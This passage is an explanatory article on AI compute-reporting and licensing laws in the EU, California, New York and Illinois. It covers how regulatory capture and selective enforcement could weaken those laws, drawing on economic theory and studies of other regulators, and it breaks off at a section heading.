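# Regulatory capture and selective enforcement of AI compute-reporting and licensing rules for large developers

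## What do the rules require of large AI developers, and who enforces them?

Compute-reporting and licensing rules for artificial intelligence are laws, or proposed laws, that place special duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. Whether a company is covered depends mainly on how much computation went into its models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and the heaviest duties fall on a small group of rich firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the duties involve providing information, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting a serious incident or registering on an official list. None of the four laws requires a developer to get government approval before training or releasing a model, though members of the US Congress have proposed rules that come closer to that.

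Laws aimed at so few firms raise the fear that large developers will use their influence to weaken the rules or escape punishment. They also raise the opposite fear, that large developers will welcome strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Both are forms of regulatory capture, in which industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. A related worry is selective enforcement, in which officials treat comparable violations differently for reasons unrelated to the law's purpose. They might be lenient towards a favoured firm or harsh towards a disliked one.

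### How training compute picks out a developer

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Computers use arithmetic to adjust those numbers as they work through the training data. A single addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, counted as the relevant law defines it.

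For ordinary language models, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model processes in training. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to produce a prediction and about four to work out the correction. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 but well below the three American states' threshold of 10^26.

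The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, partly explains why a legislature concerned about danger would measure computation. From 2027, a state department must review the act's definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell before training begins if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a company has to plan and pay for its chips in advance, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It does less well on the third because outsiders can only estimate the figure when a developer doesn't disclose it.

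Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. The California Legislature gave this as an aim, but conceded in the same findings that compute is only a proxy for risk, since models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. The three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They count compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the threshold, which leaves room for dispute about what to include.

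### Reporting, registration and licensing

People often lump these three together, but they give officials quite different powers.

A reporting rule requires a developer to give an authority specified information but lets it carry on in the meantime. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A registration rule requires a developer to put itself or its model on an official list before or while operating. Under New York's law, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office, which publishes a list of those who have filed. A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. In the United States, for example, nobody may operate a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse one.

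A disclosure requirement can closely resemble a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contact people, plus whatever else the office requires on its form. The act gives the office no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The specific sanction for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest firms covered, those with just over $500 million.

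### The four enacted laws

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model (one adaptable to many tasks) on the EU market. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, confirms that this holds wherever the provider is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises compliance.

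The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated July 8, amended the Act. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), it took effect on July 27 and gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider develops both, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. The amendment left the fines unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which follows the consolidated text of July 27, caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

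California was the first American state to enact a law regulating large AI developers, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it then rewrote. The final version, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, is closer to California's law but still has some marked differences, including a new rulemaking office in the Department of Financial Services (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois was third, on July 6, 2026. Its law, SB 315, is the first in the country to require developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

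The three state laws share most of their vocabulary, including whole paragraphs. A "frontier developer" is one that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model's escape from control, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

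| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Main duties** | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years | As in New York, but a yearly disclosure statement; independent audit every year |
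| **Start** | Duties from August 2025; Commission fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
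| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same as New York |
| **Private suits** | The Act creates no claim for damages; firms that build on a model may complain to the AI Office | None for the penalties; employees may sue over retaliation | The act creates none | The act creates none |

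The state laws rely heavily on the safety framework, a document in which a large developer describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what results would worry it, and what it would do about them. The statutes list the topics a framework must cover, but the developer sets its own standards. It may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks, which create less legal exposure than demanding ones.

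From 2028, outside auditors will check some of this in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer publishes the report with redactions. State officials may ask for access, but the same redactions can apply to their copy. California has no equivalent requirement, although its governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that these laws regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require any developer to commission one.

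All three states require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic report with each new model, report critical incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the million-dollar penalties cover only *large* frontier developers. A company that trains an enormous model on investors' money, with revenue still under $500 million, has these duties without facing those fines. This is some evidence against the idea that the state laws exist to crush newcomers. It also means that the best-funded start-ups could ignore parts of the laws at fairly low financial cost.

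Large developers risk much larger fines in the EU than in California. The EU ceiling is a fixed sum for companies with turnover up to €500 million and 3% of turnover above that, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million. In California, the same developer risks up to $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) shows that this figure is unchanged in the codified law. Ignoring exchange rates, the state would have to impose the maximum fine for about 600 violations to reach the European sum. Publicity and the cost of litigation may well hurt a company more than the state fine.

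If officials don't enforce these laws, private parties can do little in their place. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, while California reserves civil penalties to its attorney general without an equally express disclaimer. California does let employees who deal with safety risks sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Once the employee shows a link between the report and the retaliation, much of the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Illinois extended its general Whistleblower Act, which already lets employees sue over retaliation, to cover reports of violations of the new law. These suits protect employees who report problems but don't penalize the developer for the underlying violation.

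### The rise and revocation of federal reporting

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very large models, under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which staff or outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

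In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel such reports. The department then tried to make the reporting a standing requirement. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under which companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any covered training they planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The proposal gave the bureau no power to approve or forbid a training run.

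The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty rested on that order, so companies did not have to win a lawsuit or persuade Congress to end it. States then passed their own laws to fill the gap. Those laws are harder to undo because a state legislature has to repeal them, a court has to strike them down, or federal law has to override them (preemption).

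### Proposals for licensing

Interest in licensing AI developers peaked in Washington in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. In September two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework for legislation, under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. To guard against capture, the senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, and they mentioned the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates.

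The main argument for licensing is that a regulator who can withhold approval can act before a dangerous model is released, whereas an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. But the regulator has to know what a safe model looks like, and there is no settled test for that. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Licensing also gives developers more reason to try to influence officials, who could block a product worth billions, and delay hurts small companies more than rich ones. Both fears about large developers therefore get stronger as a rule moves from reporting towards licensing.

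Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme for advanced models at the Department of Energy, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and forbid a developer to deploy a covered model unless it takes part and provides the required information. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas the state laws set only maximum penalties. As introduced, the bill falls a little short of licensing because a developer must submit to testing but does not have to pass before deploying. The bill also directs the department to plan permanent federal oversight, and that plan could go further. Unless Congress acts on it first, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

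### Where officials exercise judgment

Enforcement discretion is an authority's legal freedom to choose whom to investigate, what to charge and when to settle. No regulator could work without it, but it is also where favouritism or hostility would most easily enter. The statutes leave discretion in some places that someone who had read only the headline numbers wouldn't expect.

The first step is designation, the decision about who is covered. In the EU, a provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite being above 10^25 FLOP, and theOmmission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The American states leave less to judgment because they use a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. But none of the three state acts directs an official to look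 for developers that fail to come forward, and the lists in New York and Illinois will show only those that have filed. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a government contract could in principle relieve one company of a duty that its competitor still has.

Regulators nearly everywhere can choose whether to open an investigation. The AI Office can send a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents before any finding of a violation, and it can also evaluate a model itself, but the AI Act does not oblige it to do either in a given case. State officials must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but nothing requires them to then open an investigation. Outsiders will find it hard to compare cases because all three states exempt incident reports from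 their public-records laws and publish only anonymised, aggregated information from them.

In each state, only the attorney general, an elected official, can seek the main penalties. The acts also leave room for judgment about whether a false statement was "material", whether it was reasonable and made in good faith, and how many violations a single defective framework amounts to. The acts don't define what counts as one violation, so a prosecutor might count one for the whole framework or one for every model it covers. The $1,000-a-day clauses in New York and Illinois penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but neither act defines that term, which looks like a drafting slip. In Europe, the Commission must find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, and even then a fine is optional (it "may" impose one), according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI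 Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The rules address settlement the least. None of the state acts includes settlement terms, so attorneys general rely on their general powers and their office's usual practice to decide what to accept and how much to make public. Under the AI Act, however, a provider under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

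Enforcers also make the first decision on the size of a penalty, up to a legal maximum. The state laws tie their main civil penalties to the "severity" of the violation and set no minimum. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the provider has made. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

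## What is regulatory capture, and how does it lead to uneven enforcement?

Officials who can choose whom to investigate and how much to fine can help a company without changing the law. Such help counts as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, according to the definition that *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws from the social science literature. Capture can occur in the content of a rule, in its enforcement, or in the design of the bodies that enforce it.

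Influence alone doesn't prove capture. A developer might persuade a regulator to drop a safety test that measures nothing useful, which would benefit the company without harming the public. An agency might also overlook a dangerous model because its staff are overworked, which is a policy failure but not capture if no company caused it. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise, which is particularly important in AI. Records of meetings or lobbying expenses show only that a company tried to influence policy. Proving capture also requires evidence that the company's efforts made the policy worse.

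### Stigler and Peltzman on who gains

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler claimed that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have come to identify the article with that idea.

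In Stigler's account, an industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to get cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help with fixing prices. Cash would draw new companies into the industry to share it. Stigler used this to explain why refiners preferred America's oil import quotas to a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry.

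Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses so little. Suppose a rule takes $5 a year from each of 100 million people and gives $100 million to each of five companies. The total lost equals the total gained, but hardly anyone would study the rule for a weekend to save $5, while each company could afford to spend millions defending it. According to ProMarket (2021), an online economics magazine, Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's conclusion that compact groups organise more successfully than large, scattered ones.

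In one of his case studies, Stigler examined the competition between railroads and trucks. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck serving a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler found looser limits in states where railroads carried freight over long distances, because trucks threatened that business less. He also found looser limits where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials simply wanted to protect the roads.

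Stigler's statistical evidence did not fully support his thesis. In his analysis of when states began to license eleven occupations, fewer than half of his estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results weren't robust. A critic in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler also did not think that the largest firms always gain the most. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

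Another economist, Sam Peltzman, broadened the theory in 1976. By then some consumer groups had become powerful too. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) summarises the broader view, in which officials arbitrate among competing interests and don't always side with business. An official who needs support from several groups usually won't give any one of them everything it wants.

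Peltzman has since added that a rule can benefit the public on balance and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large, established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of compliance led many smaller banks to leave the business. By the same reasoning, a compute-reporting law that burdens a start-up more than Google isn't necessarily a captured law. Anyone who alleges capture also has to show that the law departs from the public interest and that large developers helped cause this.

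### Strong capture, weak capture and the standard of proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly. Under its definition, regulation is captured when the regulated industry's own intent and action move it consistently or repeatedly, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The word "application" extends the definition to regulators that leave a strict statute unenforced.

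They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this in a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss due to capture. Capture is weak as long as

B − K − C ≥ η

where η is the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Once the left side falls below η, capture is strong, and the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it completely.

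With η set at zero, a hypothetical rule with benefits of $100 million a year and costs of $40 million has a net benefit of $60 million. If capture destroys $30 million of the benefits, the rule still leaves the public $30 million better off, so repairing it makes sense. If capture destroys $70 million, the rule does $10 million of net harm. Complying with a reporting rule usually costs little, so repeal makes sense only if capture wipes out most of the rule's benefit.

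The two fears about large AI developers correspond to two kinds of capture. In entry-barrier capture, established firms use regulation to keep competitors out, as Stigler described. In corrosive capture, firms weaken or remove rules that burden them. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably more common today, because governments have deregulated many industries since the 1970s while adding health, safety and environmental rules that firms would like to escape. Their judgment is about American regulation in general, so it gives some reason to watch for weakened AI rules but doesn't show what any particular developer is doing.

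Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who claims that a regulator has been captured to meet three requirements. They should state the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute it. They should show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also give evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

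Carpenter and Moss mainly criticize Stigler's habit of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. For example, once large American textile firms had complied with limits on cotton dust in factories, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American policy could also explain why a rule stays in place.

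Even a candid document may be weaker evidence of capture than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney argued that the commission the act created could be useful to the railroads and would come to share their views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome.

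The evidence is weaker for another supposed classic case of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the quiet influence of existing stations. According to Moss and Carpenter, David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers.

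In a review of the book, Wallach calls the three-part definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler said had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they doubt that anyone has fully proved the industry's role. They accept that their test will miss some real cases because they think false alarms are currently the more common error. Their standard suits judging what a regulator has already done, but a legislature deciding whether to restrict officials' later employment needs much less proof because it is trying to prevent capture.

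### The value of an agency's silence

Laffont and Tirole gave the theory a precise form in the 1988 working paper and published the final version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, in 1991. Their model includes a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the firm's payment and relies on the agency for information.

The firm is a monopoly with either naturally low or naturally high costs, and only the firm knows which. It can also reduce its costs through effort that Congress can't observe. Congress must pay enough for a high-cost firm to be willing to do the work. A low-cost firm can therefore pretend to be a high-cost one, reach the same result with less effort, and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent.

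The agency then investigates and either discovers the firm's true costs or learns nothing. It can report any evidence it finds or claim to have found none, but it can't forge evidence. A report that the firm has low costs lets Congress take the rent away. The firm therefore has a reason to offer the agency money, a future job or some other favour in return for silence.

For the agency to report honestly, its reward has to satisfy this condition:

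(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here s₁ is the agency's income if it reports that costs are low, s₀ is its income if it claims to have found nothing, and Φ is the rent the firm would lose. Favours are inefficient, so the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something it values at one dollar, partly because bribery is risky and partly because many officials dislike betraying their duty. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ shows that the extra income from reporting must at least match the most valuable favour the firm can afford.

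Suppose, for example, that e units of effort cost a firm e²/2 million dollars, and that Congress wants cost reductions that take a high-cost firm 10 units. Congress then has to pay $50 million. A low-cost firm that receives the same payment needs only 8 units, which cost it $32 million, so it keeps a rent of $18 million. If λ is 1, the firm can offer the agency favours worth up to $9 million. Honest reporting must therefore bring the agency at least $9 million more than silence does. If Congress offered a reward of only $8 million, the firm could outbid it.

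Congress can also make silence less valuable by asking for smaller cost reductions. If the reductions take a high-cost firm only 6 units of effort, Congress pays $18 million. A low-cost firm achieves them with 4 units, at a cost of $8 million, so its rent drops to $10 million. The necessary reward falls from $9 million to $5 million, but a high-cost firm puts less effort into cutting its costs. In the model nobody pays a bribe, yet the public still loses because, to prevent bribery, Congress has weakened the firm's incentive to cut costs. The absence of visible favours is therefore poor evidence that the threat of capture does no harm.

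Rival interest groups also do not necessarily cancel each other out. Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want the firm to produce less because production causes pollution. When Congress is poorly informed, it has a high-cost firm produce less, so these environmentalists would also like the agency to hide some of what it finds. To weaken that incentive, Congress orders higher output when it lacks information. Cutting costs is worth more at higher output, so Congress asks for more effort to cut them, which raises the low-cost firm's rent. Stronger environmentalists therefore make the firm richer. This result depends on the firm being too important to close, but it shows that an opposing lobby does not guarantee an honest regulator.

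The model applies only loosely to AI enforcement. It concerns the pay of a monopoly, whereas an AI regulator might be hiding that a developer skipped a promised safety test. Officials also tend to receive the same salary whether or not they report a violation, so s₁ equals s₀. If money were their only motive, any offer worth having would be enough to keep them silent. Conscience, reputation and the risk of exposure give them other reasons to report. Laffont and Tirole also concede that treating Congress as benevolent and immune to industry influence is an oversimplification.

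### Other routes to a lenient regulator

An agency may depend on a firm for information even when the firm hides nothing. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in complex fields even a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest may make decisions that favour industry, because industry has the knowledge. The outcome can still be better than a ban or no regulation. But firms can exploit the dependence by choosing which facts to supply or by overwhelming officials with documents. Regulators depend heavily on developers under the state AI laws, which rely on developers' own frameworks and incident reports.

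A shared outlook can have the same effect. Regulators may come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Drawing on his work, Wei and colleagues say this can happen when officials identify with the people they regulate, know them socially, or defer to their high status. Cultural capture seems likely in AI because developers and regulators can hire from the same small group of specialists. But it is hard to reconcile with the stricter definition, which requires intent by the company. The policy may be just as bad even if nobody at the company set out to win officials over.

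The prospect of a later industry job can influence officials even when no company has promised them one. Laffont and Tirole quote a warning from J. Ronald Fox, a former American assistant secretary of defense, that a military officer managing a contract might damage his chances of a second career after retirement if he controls the contractor too firmly. But job prospects can also encourage officials to enforce the rules well, since firms may want to hire those who do so most skilfully. Which effect is stronger is a question for statistical studies of other industries. Laffont and Tirole also note that bans on later employment have serious drawbacks when expertise is scarce, as it is in AI.

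Firms can also make enforcement expensive. Wei and colleagues list procedural obstruction among the direct ways industry influences policy. A hypothetical agency with $5 million a year for litigation could bring ten cases against small companies that settle quickly, at $500,000 each, or one against a large company that contests every request for documents. An agency that wants many successes will choose the ten, and the large company will escape enforcement even though nobody did it a favour.

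Legislators control the agency's budget, and firms can influence legislators through campaign contributions, lobbying and their employees' votes. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the chance that the agency learns the truth depends entirely on its budget for investigation. A general budget cut makes discovery less likely for every firm, so it weakens enforcement without making it selective. A legislator can, however, seek selective treatment by threatening a cut unless the agency drops a particular case.

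### How influence can defeat a large penalty

All these routes matter because a penalty deters only if a company expects to pay it. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

q × F > G

where q is the probability that officials detect the violation and punish it, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by releasing a model before completing the tests that its safety framework promises. Even if punishment were certain, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would leave the developer $9 million ahead after one violation. If the chance of punishment were 10%, the expected penalty would be $100,000. The expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the developer committed more than 100 violations, each with a 10% chance of the maximum penalty.

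The EU's maximum penalty for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. A 10% chance of punishment is therefore an expected cost of €60 million, six times the €10 million gain. The penalty deters as long as the probability of punishment is above one in 60, or about 1.7%.

A developer can undo this by influencing the probability alone. The 10% might be the product of four probabilities: a 50% chance that the AI Office learns of the violation, a 50% chance that it then opens a case, an 80% chance that it proves the case, and a 50% chance that it then imposes the full fine. If the developer's influence reduces the chance of opening a case from 50% to 5%, the overall probability falls to 1%. The expected cost is then €6 million, which is less than the developer gains by breaking the rule.

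The €600 million ceiling hasn't changed. To weaken deterrence as much by changing the law, EU legislators would have to publicly cut the ceiling to €60 million. But outsiders may never hear about an investigation that an agency didn't open. Developers therefore have good reason to care about an agency's staffing and priorities even after they have lost the argument over the size of the fines.

This arithmetic leaves out bad publicity, lost customers and the cost of a long investigation, any of which could make a company more careful. It also assumes the maximum fine. If the AI Office imposed a tenth of the maximum each time, that would weaken deterrence as much as a tenfold fall in the probability.

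### Selective enforcement and legitimate priorities

No authority can pursue every violation, so unequal treatment is often justified. An attorney general might reasonably sue a developer that concealed the theft of its model weights and send only a warning letter to one that filed an incident report two days late. The first violation is more dangerous, and punishing it probably does more to deter others. Enforcement becomes selective when the difference in treatment has nothing to do with the law's purpose, for example because one company's chief executive donated to a campaign or publicly criticised the governor.

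Selective enforcement and capture overlap, but either can occur without the other. If an industry persuades its regulator to stop inspecting anyone, the regulator is captured but treats all firms alike. If a politician directs an agency against a company he dislikes, enforcement is selective even though no firm has captured the agency. Political influence can also be less personal. According to Moss and Carpenter, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied America's mine safety regulator and found that political appointees affected its actions beyond the influence of the mining industry.

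In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the dangers of biased enforcement and capture are a reason not to write special laws for new technologies at all. He prefers general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which applies to everyone, whether politically favoured or not. That would remove some openings for influence, and private lawsuits don't depend on an official's willingness to act. But an attorney general also chooses whom to sue for fraud, so selective enforcement is still possible under general laws. Lawsuits over harm also tend to come after the harm, while the AI laws aim to expose dangers beforehand.

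An outsider needs evidence about comparable violations to tell selective enforcement from sensible priorities. Suppose an authority has fined Developer A for two of its four violations and Developer B for six of its 20. The authority has fined B more often, but it has punished half of A's violations and only 30% of B's. Even that difference might be fair if A's violations involved stolen model weights and B's were late forms. A proper comparison has to match cases by seriousness, past conduct and the strength of the evidence.

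It also needs a reliable denominator, the total number of violations from which the authority chose. The number of recorded violations is unreliable if officials decide where to look. An agency that inspects B every month and never inspects A will find more violations at B, and it could then punish both firms at the same rate per known violation while protecting A completely. Random inspections, or audits that cover every developer to the same standard, would make the count depend less on whom officials chose to inspect.

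Finally, officials should record their reasons when they make each decision, including a decision not to open a case. A single file proves little, because an official can always write down a respectable reason for a bad decision. Inconsistencies across files are stronger evidence. If an office drops one case because it was the company's first violation, and a month later fines another first-time violator for the same conduct, it should explain why it treated them differently.

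These records matter more in AI than in most industries because there are so few large developers. A researcher studying factories may have thousands of inspections to compare, while an AI regulator might bring only a handful of dissimilar cases in several years. Critics will be able to see whom an attorney general sued, but because incident reports are kept confidential, they will seldom know which similar cases the office chose not to pursue.

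## Do influential firms get lighter enforcement in other industries?

Researchers have used the enforcement records of older industries, which are much longer than AI's, to test whether regulators treat influential companies more leniently. Most of the better studies find that companies with political connections or jobs to offer have some advantage, though it is often modest and doesn't appear at every stage of enforcement. The cause is harder to establish, since a regulator may be lenient because of a company's donations, because the company employs many voters, or because the regulator's staff can't build a strong case.

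### Nuclear plants and the threat of a fight

Political spending can help a company even if no politician ever calls the regulator. Gordon and Hafer (2005) argued in *Flexing Muscle* that it can work as a warning. An agency that penalises a company may have to defend its decision against the company's political allies, but it can't tell in advance which companies would enlist them. A company that spends heavily on politics shows that it would. In their model, the agency therefore monitors large donors less than small ones, and large donors, expecting this, comply less.

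A test of the model used Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections of 63 privately operated plants and the political spending of their parent companies. The data fitted the prediction that the commission would monitor big spenders' plants less. If the model is right, counts of known violations make these companies look safer than they are.

The main weakness is that companies choose how much to spend. A large utility might donate more and also employ better engineers, which would give inspectors a good reason to visit less often. Separating the two explanations is hard with only 63 plants.

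### Securities enforcement

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the financial reporting of American public companies. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, studied firms and executives with long-term political connections through campaign contributions and lobbying. On average, the SEC was less likely to take enforcement action against connected firms, and it imposed lower penalties on those it did prosecute. Contributions worked best when they went to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC.

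This last result makes some innocent explanations less likely. If connected firms fared better only because they had better accountants, it shouldn't matter which politicians received their money. But the firms in Correia's study chose their connections, and a company that expects trouble with the SEC has more reason to seek political connections. That would make connections look less useful than they are, though other differences between firms could have the opposite effect.

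Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured*, found a different pattern at an earlier stage of oversight. SEC staff regularly review companies' filings and send comment letters asking them to explain or correct something. Politically connected firms received more of these reviews, which also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. The researchers concluded that this is inconsistent with a captured SEC, which would presumably review connected firms less.

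Both findings can be true. A comment letter is a mild measure that usually leads to better disclosure, while an enforcement action can lead to a large penalty. The SEC might examine connected firms closely but still hesitate to punish them. Close reviews might also prevent violations, so there would be less to punish.

Politicians may also protect a company because its workers vote. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) presents research by Jonas Heese, who found that large employers were less likely to face SEC enforcement. He argued that earlier studies had overlooked this because they attributed all political influence to firms' connections. A company with 100,000 employees may get lenient treatment without donating anything, and this wouldn't count as capture even if it left the public worse off.

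### Clean-air penalties after close elections

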